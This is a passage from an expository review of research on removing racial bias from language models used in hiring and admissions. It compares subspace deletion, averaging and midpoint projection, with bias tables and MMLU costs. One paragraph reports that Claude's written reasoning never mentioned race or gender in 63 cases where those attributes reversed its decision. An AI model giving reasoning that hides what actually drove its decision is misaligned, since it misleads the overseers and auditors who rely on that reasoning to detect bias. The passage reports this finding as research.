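| Admissions | None | 13.54 | 58.0% | 49.8% | 51.8% | 62.0% |
| Admissions | Averaging | 5.75 | 59.5% | 62.8% | 61.8% | 57.5% |
| Admissions | Deleting | 2.60 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 64.5% | 62.3% |
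| Hiring | None | 8.55 | 63.8% | 62.0% | 62.3% | 69.5% |
| Hiring | Averaging | 5.31 | 66.0% | 67.5% | 67.3% | 66.0% |
| Hiring | Deleting | 0.00 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Deleting the subspace worked well for admissions, but in hiring it produced a perfect score only because Gemma rejected every applicant. Averaging did less damage and still reduced the bias. In Llama, the interventions reduced bias in admissions but not in hiring.

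The size of the subspace may explain the damage. Hard debiasing with one word for each of four groups removes at most three directions, while Nguyen and Tan's subspace for Gemma has 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions. A subspace that large probably contains much besides race, including other information that names convey. Nullspace projection carries a similar risk when it removes many directions.

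### Whether the race subspace transfers

The same debiased word vectors can be reused across applications. Intervening inside a language model would be similarly convenient if one race subspace worked for every prompt. Nguyen and Tan tested this by finding a subspace in the admissions task and averaging over it elsewhere.

| New setting for Gemma | Bias score before | Bias score after | Change in average acceptance rate |
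|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 7.28 | 2.67 | +4.3 points |
| Admissions, with the profile as a bulleted list | 9.50 | 3.11 | −37.2 points |
| Admissions, with race stated and no name | 22.32 | 4.83 | +20.5 points |

The subspace transferred to hiring, but deleting a random subspace of the same size also reduced the score there, to 3.95, so some of the improvement may have little to do with race. With a bulleted list, the model accepted only about 4% of applicants after the intervention, so the lower score does not count as a success. When the prompt stated race, replacing Gemma's entire vector at that layer with an average worked almost as well as changing the race subspace. Llama's subspace transferred even less well than Gemma's.

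Stating race also reversed the direction of Gemma's bias. With names, it accepted 62% of White applicants and about 50% of Black applicants; with race stated, it accepted 19% and 57%. Names and labels gave different results in static embeddings too, but here the difference changes which group the model rejects more often, so an auditor who used only labels would reach the opposite conclusion from one who used only names.

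### Moving candidates to a racial midpoint

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, got better transfer with a simpler method. They first showed that fairness instructions can stop working when a hiring prompt becomes more realistic. With a basic prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, open models had racial gaps in interview rates of no more than about two percentage points. Adding Meta's location and culture to the prompt raised the gap in Mistral Small 24B to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction.

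Removing the mentions of diversity from Meta's description of its culture made little difference. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning did not help detect the bias. In 63 cases where changing the candidate's race or gender reversed Claude's decision, Claude never mentioned either one in its reasoning.

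To reduce the gap, Karvonen and Marks averaged each open model's internal vectors for text about White people and for text about Black people, using a separate set of artificial scenarios. They subtracted one average from the other, rescaled the entries to stop the most variable ones from dominating, and set the result to length 1. During hiring decisions, they moved every vector *v* to the midpoint between the two groups along this direction, *u*:

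$$v'=v-(v\cdot u-b)\,u$$

The number *b* is the midpoint between the White and Black averages. If these lie at 6 and 4 along the direction, the program moves every vector to 5. It does this for every word at every layer, and likewise for gender.

Dev and Phillips's projection for static vectors uses the same formula with *b* = 0. This removes the racial difference just as completely, but in this example it would move every vector's value along the direction from around 5 to 0, far from the values the model normally processes. In early tests, setting this value to zero left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, and using the midpoint instead avoided the problem.

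After the intervention, the racial and gender gaps were usually below one percentage point and always below 2.5. Average acceptance rates in settings without bias changed by at most 1.8 points. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B, and 3.7 for the smaller Gemma-3 12B, a noticeable drop for software that also needs to judge qualifications.

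The strongest evidence comes from CVs without names, to which Karvonen and Marks added membership of an alumni group for either a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse, or Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured alumni of the Black colleges, and the intervention greatly reduced this preference, although the researchers had not used colleges to find the direction. Researchers usually test seed-based debiasing on other names of the same kind, so switching from names to colleges is a harder test. Colleges also differ in prestige and specialisms, but a direction derived from race would be less likely to remove those effects.

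### What separates the two results from each other and from seed lists

Karvonen and Marks's intervention may have transferred better because they used larger models, compared two racial groups instead of four, and changed one racial direction at every layer. Nguyen and Tan changed hundreds of dimensions at a single layer, and only at the end of the prompt. Neither study varied these choices one at a time, so it isn't clear which mattered. The tests also differed in difficulty. Karvonen and Marks always presented CVs to a screening agent, while Nguyen and Tan switched from names to stated race.

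Karvonen and Marks reduced gaps that favoured Black candidates, while Nguyen and Tan reduced gaps in Gemma that favoured White and Asian applicants. Only Nguyen and Tan included Asian and Latino names. Extending the midpoint method to those names would require a centre for several groups and at least one more direction, much as Manzini and colleagues' version of hard debiasing did for word vectors.

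Both interventions happen while the model is running, so a user can switch them off when race is relevant, much as a user can keep or drop Zhao and colleagues' reserved coordinate. But both require access to the model's internal vectors. An employer using a closed model through a website or programming interface can test the model's decisions but can't remove a direction from those vectors.

Neither method is designed to make occupations race-neutral. Karvonen and Marks write that a model may still contain job stereotypes after the intervention, and they tested only information technology CVs. A model could treat Black and White programmers equally and still write that most housekeepers are Hispanic. The tests also measure decisions, so they don't show whether a classifier could recover race from the altered vectors. Dwyer and colleagues' classifier did recover ethnic associations from debiased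 static vectors.
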